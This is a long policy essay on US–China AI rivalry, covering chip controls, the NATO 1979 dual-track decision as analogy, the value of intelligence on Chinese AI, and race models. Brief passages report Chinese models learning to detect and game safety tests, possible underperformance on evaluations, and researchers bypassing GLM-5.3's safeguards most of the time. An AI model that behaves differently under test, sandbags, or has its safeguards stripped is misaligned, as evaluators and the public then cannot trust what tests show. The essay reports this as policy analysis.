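**Fixed controls with separate safety channels.** In an AI Frontiers article, Brundage and Werner call for a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States keeps competing with China while cooperating on shared dangers. They want Washington to reassure Beijing that it won't use AI to undermine the Chinese government, and to repair flaws in open-source software that everyone uses. The two countries would eventually verify each other's commitments, probably by tracking computing power. Brundage and Werner don't say how Washington should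 handle the chip controls during the talks. It could announce stable controls and keep them separate from the talks. In its 1979 dual-track decision, by contrast, NATO offered to negotiate over the missiles it planned to deploy.

Its advantage over the September approach is predictability. If Chinese leaders knew what they could buy for the next two years, they would have less reason to treat each round of talks as cover for the next restriction. But the United States would give up the ability to respond quickly to smuggling or to reward good behavior.

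The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a change. The Commerce Department says the November rule stops companies from evading existing restrictions, while Beijing treats it as a new restriction. If Washington promised stable controls, it would have to state in advance whether it could still close loopholes. A fixed performance limit can also become stricter over time. The January rule allows case-by-case sales of chips below 21,000 TPP, but as American laboratories move to faster chips, that limit leaves Chinese buyers further behind. Allowing China to buy chips two generations behind the best would keep the gap steadier.

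Domestic politics would make such a promise hard to keep. A scandal over chip sales to China, for example, could increase pressure for tighter controls, and a promise to Beijing might not survive it.

### The Shenzhen meeting as a test

Two days before the new rule took effect, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect.

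But Xi had strong reasons to attend, whatever he thought of the rule. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and a truce that had lowered tariffs was due to expire in January, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. Much of the rule's effect was also still to come. Data centers with Chinese customers had until February to get licenses, and the public could comment until January 19, so Beijing could still hope Washington would soften the rule.

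February will therefore be a better test. If the two governments are still holding the AI dialogue after Chinese companies lose access to rented chips, that will be stronger evidence that controls and talks can continue together. If Beijing suspends the dialogue and blames the rule, American officials will have a clearer idea of what they give up by imposing the controls. Even if the dialogue survives, neither government will be able to tell whether it would have achieved more without the rule.

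## What do NATO's 1979 dual-track decision and other Cold War hedges show?

The United States has previously combined pressure with talks when it was unsure what a rival wanted. On December 12, 1979, NATO decided both to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles. Eight years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles of that kind. Brundage and Werner's "dual-track strategy" for AI shares its name with the NATO decision. But NATO had advantages that an AI policy would lack, and it went through a very dangerous year before it got a treaty.

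### Why NATO chose both tracks

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could hit almost any target in Western Europe. NATO had no land-based missile there that could reach Soviet territory. West German leaders feared that in a crisis an American president would have to choose between backing down and firing missiles from the United States, which would invite an attack on American cities.

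Western officials disagreed about what the SS-20 was for. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) contains declassified records of the debate. In one, State Department analyst Arva Floyd rejected the view that the missile went "well beyond rational defensive needs" and argued that Soviet planners saw it as insurance in case a conventional war went badly. A Soviet general later claimed that the missile had let Moscow "hold all of Europe hostage", but Burr thinks this was probably an exaggeration.

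The Carter administration could choose a policy without settling that argument. Its officials compared four options in 1978, and the table shows how each might have turned out under the two readings of Moscow.

| Option | If Moscow wanted limits | If Moscow wanted an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing forces | Nobody pursues the limits | The SS-20s go unanswered |
| Deploy missiles without talks | Relations worsen and a deal becomes less likely | NATO gets an answer to the SS-20s |
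| Talk without deploying missiles | A deal is possible, but NATO has little to trade | Moscow adds SS-20s while the talks drag on |
| Deploy missiles and offer talks | Both sides can accept limits | NATO still gets its missiles |

The officials made no recommendation, but they found the last option's drawbacks far less serious than the others'. They considered existing forces "completely inadequate" for reassuring West Germany and thought missiles without talks could badly damage relations with Moscow.

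NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead. The United States would withdraw 1,000 older warheads from Europe and offer Moscow equal, verifiable limits on both countries' land-based missiles of this class. NATO would review how many missiles it needed once the talks produced results. Deployment would start in 1983, and NATO gave up little by waiting until then because the missiles were still in development.

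NATO never settled whether it wanted to keep its new missiles or trade them away in an arms control deal. Lutsch (2020), in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, quotes a report for ministers which stated that arms control must be "a complement to, not a substitute for" the missiles. But the governments lacked the political will to rule out a deal that would cancel all of them.

### Talks, missiles and a walkout

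In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel planned US missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types, a proposal that became known as the zero option (Reagan, *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, 1981). According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told colleagues that the Soviets would certainly refuse, but that the offer would leave them "set back on their heels" whether or not they accepted.

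Moscow refused, but this revealed little about its intentions. Even a Soviet government that wanted limits would have hesitated to scrap hundreds of working missiles in return for NATO cancelling missiles it had not yet deployed. Time magazine called the offer "simply nonnegotiable" for much the same reason.

In July 1982, during a walk in the woods near Geneva, the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went through a compromise that Nitze had no authority to offer. The Soviet Union would sharply reduce its SS-20s. The United States would deploy cruise missiles but give up the Pershing II, which worried Moscow more because it would arrive much faster.

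Both governments rejected the deal. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Weinberger to oppose it, and Reagan turned it down. The Kremlin probably thought it could hold out for no American missiles at all, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. Peter Swiers, then at the State Department, recalled another objection in ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats. Neither side could be sure how many mobile missiles the other was hiding under a numerical limit, whereas seeing a single missile would prove a breach of a complete ban.

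Moscow meanwhile kept deploying SS-20 missiles. Nitze counted 140 at the time of NATO's decision and 360 by November 1983. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had announced a freeze on SS-20 deployments in March 1982. A year later Reagan complained, in a speech the Los Angeles Times printed as *Address on Defense and National Security*, that Soviet warheads on missiles of this class had risen from 800 at the end of 1979 to more than 1,200 by August 1982. His figures don't show how many of those warheads Moscow added after the freeze.

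On November 22, 1983, West Germany's parliament approved deploying Pershing II missiles, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day. NATO's planners had predicted that a deployment of this size would bring Moscow into serious negotiations, and at that point they looked completely wrong.

### The war scare

From November 2 to 11, shortly before the vote, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on an unusual alert. According to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), one Soviet air army prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons as part of the alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for the US Air Force in Europe, chose not to respond with a Western alert.

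*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a secret review that the president's intelligence advisory board completed in 1990. The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had warned him how frightened Soviet commanders might be.

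In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) instead argues from archives across the former Warsaw Pact that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise concealed an attack and never considered striking first. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union during the exercise, had told the head of East Germany's secret police in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Both accounts could be partly right, since air force commanders might have prepared for an attack that leaders in Moscow didn't expect.

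NATO's hedge may have added to the danger. A CIA report in the National Security Archive's collection found that the Pershing II's short flight time gave Moscow another reason to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany only after the exercise, so during it Moscow could only have been reacting to the plan to deploy them.

A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them it did not intend to attack, without being soft on them. Such reassurance would have been compatible with both of NATO's tracks from the beginning, since it required no change in the missile program.

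### The treaty and its end

The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, which opened in March, just as Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

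The INF Treaty allowed five types of on-site inspection (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). Inspections also needed the consent of the countries that hosted the missiles (*Implementing the INF-Treaty*). Harahan (2019) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, with American inspectors present. Inspections continued for another ten years.

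The treaty later failed. The State Department reported every year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Washington accused Moscow of testing and then fielding a banned cruise missile, which Moscow denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019. The U.S. Department of Defense said that its own programs for such missiles were still "in the early stages" because it had complied with the treaty. The hedge had lapsed once the treaty seemed secure. NATO had missiles in development in 1979, before the talks began, but in 2019 the United States still had no equivalent missile ready, five years after it first publicly accused Russia.

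### Why did Moscow agree?

One explanation is Western firmness. Brezhnev did not believe NATO would go through with the deployment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Once NATO deployed the missiles, Moscow could remove the Pershing IIs only by making a deal. Edward Rowny, who led the separate American talks on long-range weapons, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that if Nitze had traded the Pershing II away in 1982, the United States would never have got a satisfactory treaty.

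The timing gives this view some support, because Moscow agreed to return to arms talks before Gorbachev took over. But when Moscow first proposed new talks, in mid-1984, the subject was weapons in space, and American officials thought it mainly wanted to stop Reagan's missile-defense program. The missiles in Europe may therefore not have been the reason it returned.

Another explanation for the INF Treaty is Gorbachev. Soviet records described in the National Security Archive's *The INF Treaty and the Washington Summit* (2007) show that he was willing to go much further on arms cuts than the Americans expected. He gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did and accepted inspections that American officials had once thought unattainable. Under Brezhnev and Andropov, the Soviet Union had responded to the same Western policy by deploying more SS-20s and walking out of the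 talks, so firmness alone wasn't enough.

Economic strain probably mattered too. ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* argues that the Soviet Union could not keep up with NATO in a technological race. That helps explain why a Soviet leader would want to end the competition, but it explains the timing less well, because the economy was already in trouble while Moscow was adding SS-20s.

The peace movements failed to stop the deployment, but they influenced what the United States offered. Dutch and West German Social Democrats were discussing a zero option before Reagan took office. History News Network quotes Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, saying that being willing to do away with the missiles was the most plausible way to defend them against street protests. The protests may also have delayed a deal by encouraging Moscow to wait for European governments to give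 in.

These explanations are compatible. NATO's missiles gave Gorbachev something to gain from a treaty, and he was much more willing than his predecessors to make one. Nobody can know whether he would have scrapped the SS-20s if NATO had not deployed its own missiles.

The case does show that a hedge can work without a correct guess about the other side. NATO prepared its own missiles while Moscow was adding more, and the offer was still available when a different leader came to power. According to research cited by Lutsch, the big change in Reagan's view of Gorbachev's intentions came in 1987 and 1988. US and Soviet negotiators had therefore done much of the work on the treaty before Reagan made up his mind about Gorbachev.

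But the peaceful ending is very weak evidence that the hedge was safe. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the hedge added a 5 percent chance of nuclear war and that it added none. Seeing no war should lower their confidence in the first view only from 50 to about 49 percent (0.95 divided by 1.95), because a policy that dangerous would still end peacefully 19 times out of 20.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

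The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was a different kind of hedge from NATO's 1979 threat to deploy new missiles unless talks succeeded. Each superpower promised not to build a nationwide defense against long-range missiles, but could keep doing research in case the other cheated. Each could defend two small sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The treaty banned testing of defenses based at sea, in the air or in space, but did not ban laboratory research.

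This arrangement gave both sides plenty of warning. A nationwide defense needed huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could see. In 1983 the United States spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar only in September 1989, and publicly admitted the breach the following month. The United States could safely spend six years arguing about it because one radar was far from a working defense.

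However, continuing the research made an arms agreement harder to reach. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on defenses meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Nitze then pressed for one package covering both offensive and defensive weapons, according to *The Strategic Concept*, another chapter of his biography. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered very deep nuclear cuts if the United States would confine its missile-defense work to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. The INF Treaty became possible the following February, when Gorbachev stopped linking it to missile defense.

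In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty so it could build missile defenses, mainly against smaller powers. The program had begun as insurance against Soviet cheating but had acquired other purposes, and Washington came to value it more than the treaty.

An AI version of this hedge would cap large training runs while allowing smaller-scale research to continue. It would probably provide less warning than limits on missile defense, because a missile defense design can't stop missiles until somebody builds the radars and interceptors. A better algorithm could let a laboratory train a much more capable model without exceeding the cap.

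### How well does the comparison with AI hold up?

Missiles are much easier to count and destroy than software. An inspector can watch a crew destroy an SS-20, but can't confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a model. Chips are more like missiles, but the roughly 600,000 Nvidia chips reported to be waiting in Hong Kong outnumber all the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty by more than 200 to one. Chips also have many civilian uses, so the United States and China couldn't ban them completely and treat a single sighting as proof of cheating. A cap on training is closer to the numerical limit that Nitze and Kvitsinsky discussed, which Swiers thought was too hard to verify.

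NATO also had a deadline. Moscow knew the missiles would arrive in late 1983 and what it had to do to prevent that. AI companies release new models every few months, so there is no single event for Beijing to prevent by making a deal.

Waiting is also riskier with AI. Four years passed between NATO's decision and the first deployments. In the earlier example, what a laboratory could do with its chips grew 12-fold a year, which would be about 20,000-fold over four years. Washington could create a deadline by announcing a new chip restriction that would take effect in six months unless inspections had begun. To be believed, it would have to be willing both to impose the restriction and to cancel it.

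The 1979 decision also belonged to governments, which could decide whether any missile was deployed. But relying on several governments made it fragile, because Moscow could hope to divide them. Denmark asked for a six-month delay, Belgium and the Netherlands put off accepting missiles, and West Germany refused to be the only host on the European continent. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes Moscow as betting that elections would break NATO's unity.

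American AI companies will keep building models whether or not Washington uses them as a threat. Washington therefore can't offer to cancel the next generation of models unless it first gets legal power to stop those models, such as the blocking power Amodei has proposed. Chip controls are more like the NATO decision, because they depend on governments and manufacturers in allied countries. Beijing could try to divide that group too.

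The biggest difference is that NATO could trade its missiles away without losing much. They were unpopular, and their main purpose was to counter a threat that the treaty removed. Even so, some officials wanted to keep them. Weinberger and Perle would not give up the Pershing II in 1982, and in late 1985 West Germany's defense ministry thought NATO needed at least 300 to 400 warheads of this class. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* shows that the prospect of a treaty caused controversy in Bonn rather than enthusiasm.

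American officials are far more attached to their lead in AI. They see it as a source of wealth, military power and protection against China, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt any offer to give it up. Restrictions on chips would be easier to trade, because Washington values them mainly for their effect on China. But Moscow badly wanted the Pershing IIs gone, whereas Beijing has been turning away many of the chips Washington already allows it to buy.

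## How much would better information about Chinese AI practices be worth?

Washington could try to learn more about how China builds and controls its AI before choosing a policy. The value of information is how much having it improves a decision on average, so information that could never change the decision is worth nothing.

The invented scores for racing, an unverified pause deal and a hedge were 30, 80 and 70 if China is sincere, and 40, 5 and 35 if it is a rival. At even odds, the hedge has the highest average score, 52.5. An official who knew whether China was sincere would sign the pause deal with a sincere China and race against a rival, for an average of 60 (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40). Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 7.5 points.

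Without the hedge, the best choice at even odds would be the pause deal, worth only 42.5 points, and perfect knowledge would be worth 17.5. A good hedge reduces the value of information because it does fairly well in both cases.

No intelligence agency can offer certainty. Suppose an agency's report on China's intentions is right 80 percent of the time. If the agency concludes that China is sincere, the chance of sincerity rises to 80 percent, and the pause deal (65) beats the hedge (63). If it concludes that China is a rival, the chance of sincerity falls to 20 percent, and the hedge (42) beats racing (38). The average of 65 and 42 is 53.5, only 1 point more than the 52.5 expected without the report.

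| How often the report is right | Value with the hedge available | Value without the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 3.25 | 13.25 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 17.5 |

With the hedge available, a report that is right less than 75 percent of the time is worthless, because Washington would hedge no matter what the agency concluded. A finding that China is a rival would justify racing only if such reports were right more than about 89 percent of the time.

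These results depend on the hedge being good. With the weaker hedge considered earlier, which scored only 20 against a rival, perfect knowledge would be worth 15 points. Some information could also improve the hedge. If knowing where China keeps its chips helped inspectors notice cheating sooner and restored the hedge's score from 20 to 35, the hedge would be worth 7.5 points more at even odds.

The value of better information also depends on the starting odds. An official who is 95 percent sure that China is a rival would race, and would value perfect knowledge at only 2.5 points, so the people most certain that China won't slow down see the least value in checking.

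### Five facts that could change a decision

China's answers to American offers provide some evidence of its intentions. Several more practical facts could also change what Washington does.

| Fact about China | American decision it could change |
|---|---|
| Whether laboratories delay releases after dangerous test results | How long American companies should wait before using or releasing their own models |
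| How well laboratories protect model weights | Whether limits on Chinese developers would also keep dangerous models from criminals and other governments |
| Whether regulators can stop a training run | How much to give up for a promise from Beijing |
| How much computing power developers have | How strict chip controls should be and how fast inspectors must work |
| What the military is building | Which limits China could accept and which data centers it could open |

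For example, a two-month wait before American companies used each new model for research could take up a quarter of an eight-month lead, but half of a four-month one. Officials who agreed about Chinese intentions might still change their minds about the wait after learning the size of the lead.

### What American tests have found

The best public evidence on the gap comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, NIST, now calls it CAISSI, adopting Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job includes testing rival countries' models for dangerous abilities and hidden malicious behavior.

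In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. In the other, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so success doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

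| Chinese model | Date of test or report | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | CAISI placed it below even older American models, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, at hacking and programming |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI estimated that it was about 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI found it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and at hacking to one from February 2026 |
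| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report |

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. When Z.ai released it in June, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking. UK AISI put the hacking gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

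Policymakers could know how far Chinese models trail American ones without knowing how dangerous the Chinese models are. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could do the same. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in hacking. Five months is not much less than six, and the bigger change is that a model five months behind can now do serious harm.

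AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

This supports an argument that Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made in June. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) wants officials to measure what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because reports about who is ahead lead to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A hospital deciding how urgently to repair its software needs to know what attackers can do with a Chinese model, and whether an American model is better hardly matters.

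Remler complains of an "analytical vacuum" in American policy. When *Red Lines* came out, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late. Remler wants a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, a classified testing program at the Energy Department, and a public report on Chinese AI twice a year.

Technical difficulty doesn't explain most of the delay. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat inside the department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The Kimi K3 assessment came out seven days after the model did. Continuity is another problem. Representative Ro Khanna complained to the department in August that CAISI had no permanent leader, that one leader had lasted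 only four days in April, and that it had stopped publishing findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026).

The Commerce Department also promotes American AI, so it has an interest in the results of CAISI's evaluations. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. The later findings that the gap was narrowing are more credible because the department had less reason to welcome them.

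Tests may also become less reliable as models learn to recognize them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the ability had been close to zero in Chinese models a few months earlier and was now near American levels.

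CAISI's published results also cover only models that Chinese companies have chosen to release. They can't show what a laboratory is training now, or what it would do if a test went badly.

### What Chinese laboratories and regulators reveal

Some Chinese organizations have written down how they intend to manage AI risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Z.ai and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Such documents are useful mainly because outsiders can compare them with what laboratories later do.

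On August 14, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai would use the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, and would meanwhile give access only to selected security partners. So at least one leading Chinese laboratory has delayed a release because of a dangerous ability.

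By late September, Fasano and colleagues could use simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai had also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publishing the weights. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power. The two-week delay gave defenders a little time to repair their software, but no delay could have made the safeguards permanent.

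Z.ai also announced only a delay in publication, so it could keep using GLM-5.3 to help build its next model. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would prevent that kind of use. The episode therefore does little to help predict how much of its lead the United States would lose by waiting.

Outsiders know much less about how Chinese laboratories guard their unreleased models. Theft is hardly a concern for GLM-5.3, since its weights are free to download. Security will matter more if Chinese companies start keeping their best models to themselves, and the House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to those models.

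China's regulators have considerable power over finished products. Remler describes a central registry of public-facing AI products, whose developers must submit documents and pass a security assessment before launch. Rules from 2023 also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler regards this system as a tool for political control, not for safety as Westerners understand it. But an official who can block a chatbot for criticizing the Party might also be able to block one that helps make a biological weapon. The rules apply just before launch, however, so they don't show whether anyone would notice a dangerous training run and stop it partway through.

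Safety testing in China is also partly hidden. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, rated 15 models in July 2025 but kept most of the results anonymous. Anonymous scores can show whether models are generally improving but not which laboratory has a problem. The academy has since invited companies to register for a new round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The authorities began building a national safety benchmark in July 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers, which have little to do with catastrophe.

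Estimates of China's total computing power could be too low or too high, because smugglers bring in uncounted chips and Beijing has left many licensed chips waiting in Hong Kong. Computing power is also hard to infer from the abilities of finished models, because a laboratory that distills American models can get a given result with fewer chips. The House committees think that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation.

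Military work is the hardest to observe. Remler writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party's requests, although practical obstacles slow the armed forces' use of commercial AI. According to a Chinese summary of the report on the website Huxiu, leading models can already support intelligence analysis and military planning, but power consumption and delays have kept them from wide deployment. The House committees drew on classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so American officials presumably know more than the public.

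Personal contact can fill some of the gaps. Singer, Elmgren and Guest used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources to study the China AI Safety and Development Association in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). They found that the association's experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, and that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The association did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Satellite imagery could not have revealed any of this. Even after this research, the association's exact relationship with the government remained unclear.

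### When information makes a race more dangerous

Better information is harmful in some models of technology races. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

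Suppose there are two teams, that each considers losing as bad as a disaster, and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The chance of disaster then depends on what the teams know:

- Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own: 0 percent
- Each team knows only its own capability: 33 percent
- Both teams know both capabilities: 42 percent

A team that knows nothing has little reason to reduce safety, because a small reduction only slightly improves its chance of winning. When both teams know the gap between them, the leader must reduce safety until the follower can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. In this example, the leader's safety level equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1.

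Information is therefore most dangerous when it reveals a close race. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when teams have no information about capabilities, and learning that the gap is larger than 0.5 makes the race safer. Less hostility also reduces the danger. In the original example, if each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the danger with full information would fall from 42 to 23 percent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu et al., 2024) also finds that knowing a rival's capability increases the danger under some conditions.

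Published estimates that China is four to eight months behind might have this effect, because both countries learn from them that the race is fairly close. A secret American estimate would be different, since China could not respond to it. But keeping the gap secret would probably achieve little, because Chinese laboratories can test American models through ordinary accounts and anyone can download Chinese models. The finding also concerns capability, so it is no reason to avoid learning whether a regulator can stop a training run or how well a laboratory protects its model weights.

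The United States has had the opposite experience, of racing against a lead that didn't exist. In the late 1950s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. After studying satellite photographs in 1961, intelligence analysts concluded that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. In the model, the United States' discovery that it was so far ahead should have made the race safer. But it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so the discovery was worth much less than it could have been.

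### Deception and spying

If Chinese officials know what evidence Washington is watching, they can try to fake it. Suppose a sincere China would delay a dangerous release 80 percent of the time and a rival China 20 percent. Seeing whether China delays is then worth 1 point, the same as the 80 percent accurate report. Now suppose the rival learns that Washington is watching for delays and stages enough of them to raise its own rate to 60 percent. An American who knew about the staging would be only 57 percent confident that China is sincere after a delay and 33 percent without one. The hedge is the best choice in both cases, so the evidence would be worth nothing.

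An American official who didn't know would do worse. After a delay, this official would be 80 percent confident and sign the pause deal, often with a rival. The average result would be 47.5, which is 5 points below what the hedge would achieve without any evidence. Washington should therefore give more weight to facts that are hard to fake. China could stage a two-week delay fairly easily, but hiding the electricity use of a large data center would be much harder. A model that passes hard hacking tests has the ability, although one that fails them might be performing below its ability.

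Spies can learn things that public evidence doesn't show, but their discovery could ruin the talks. If a sincere China abandoned a verified deal after catching American spies, the score would fall from 70 for the hedge to 30 for racing. If China is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, the expected loss from discovery is 20 points. An operation that provided the 80 percent accurate report would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was below about 5 percent, even before counting the operation's cost. That limit is probably too strict, since both countries expect to be spied on and have kept talking despite public accusations of hacking. The loss would be larger if the spies had posed as inspectors or visiting scientists, because China might then refuse all inspections and scientific contact.

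The timing of a discovery also matters. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, two weeks before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris. Eisenhower refused to apologize, and the summit collapsed. The U-2 flights had given Washington good evidence that the Soviet bomber force was smaller than feared. Satellites soon took over much of the surveillance without entering Soviet airspace.
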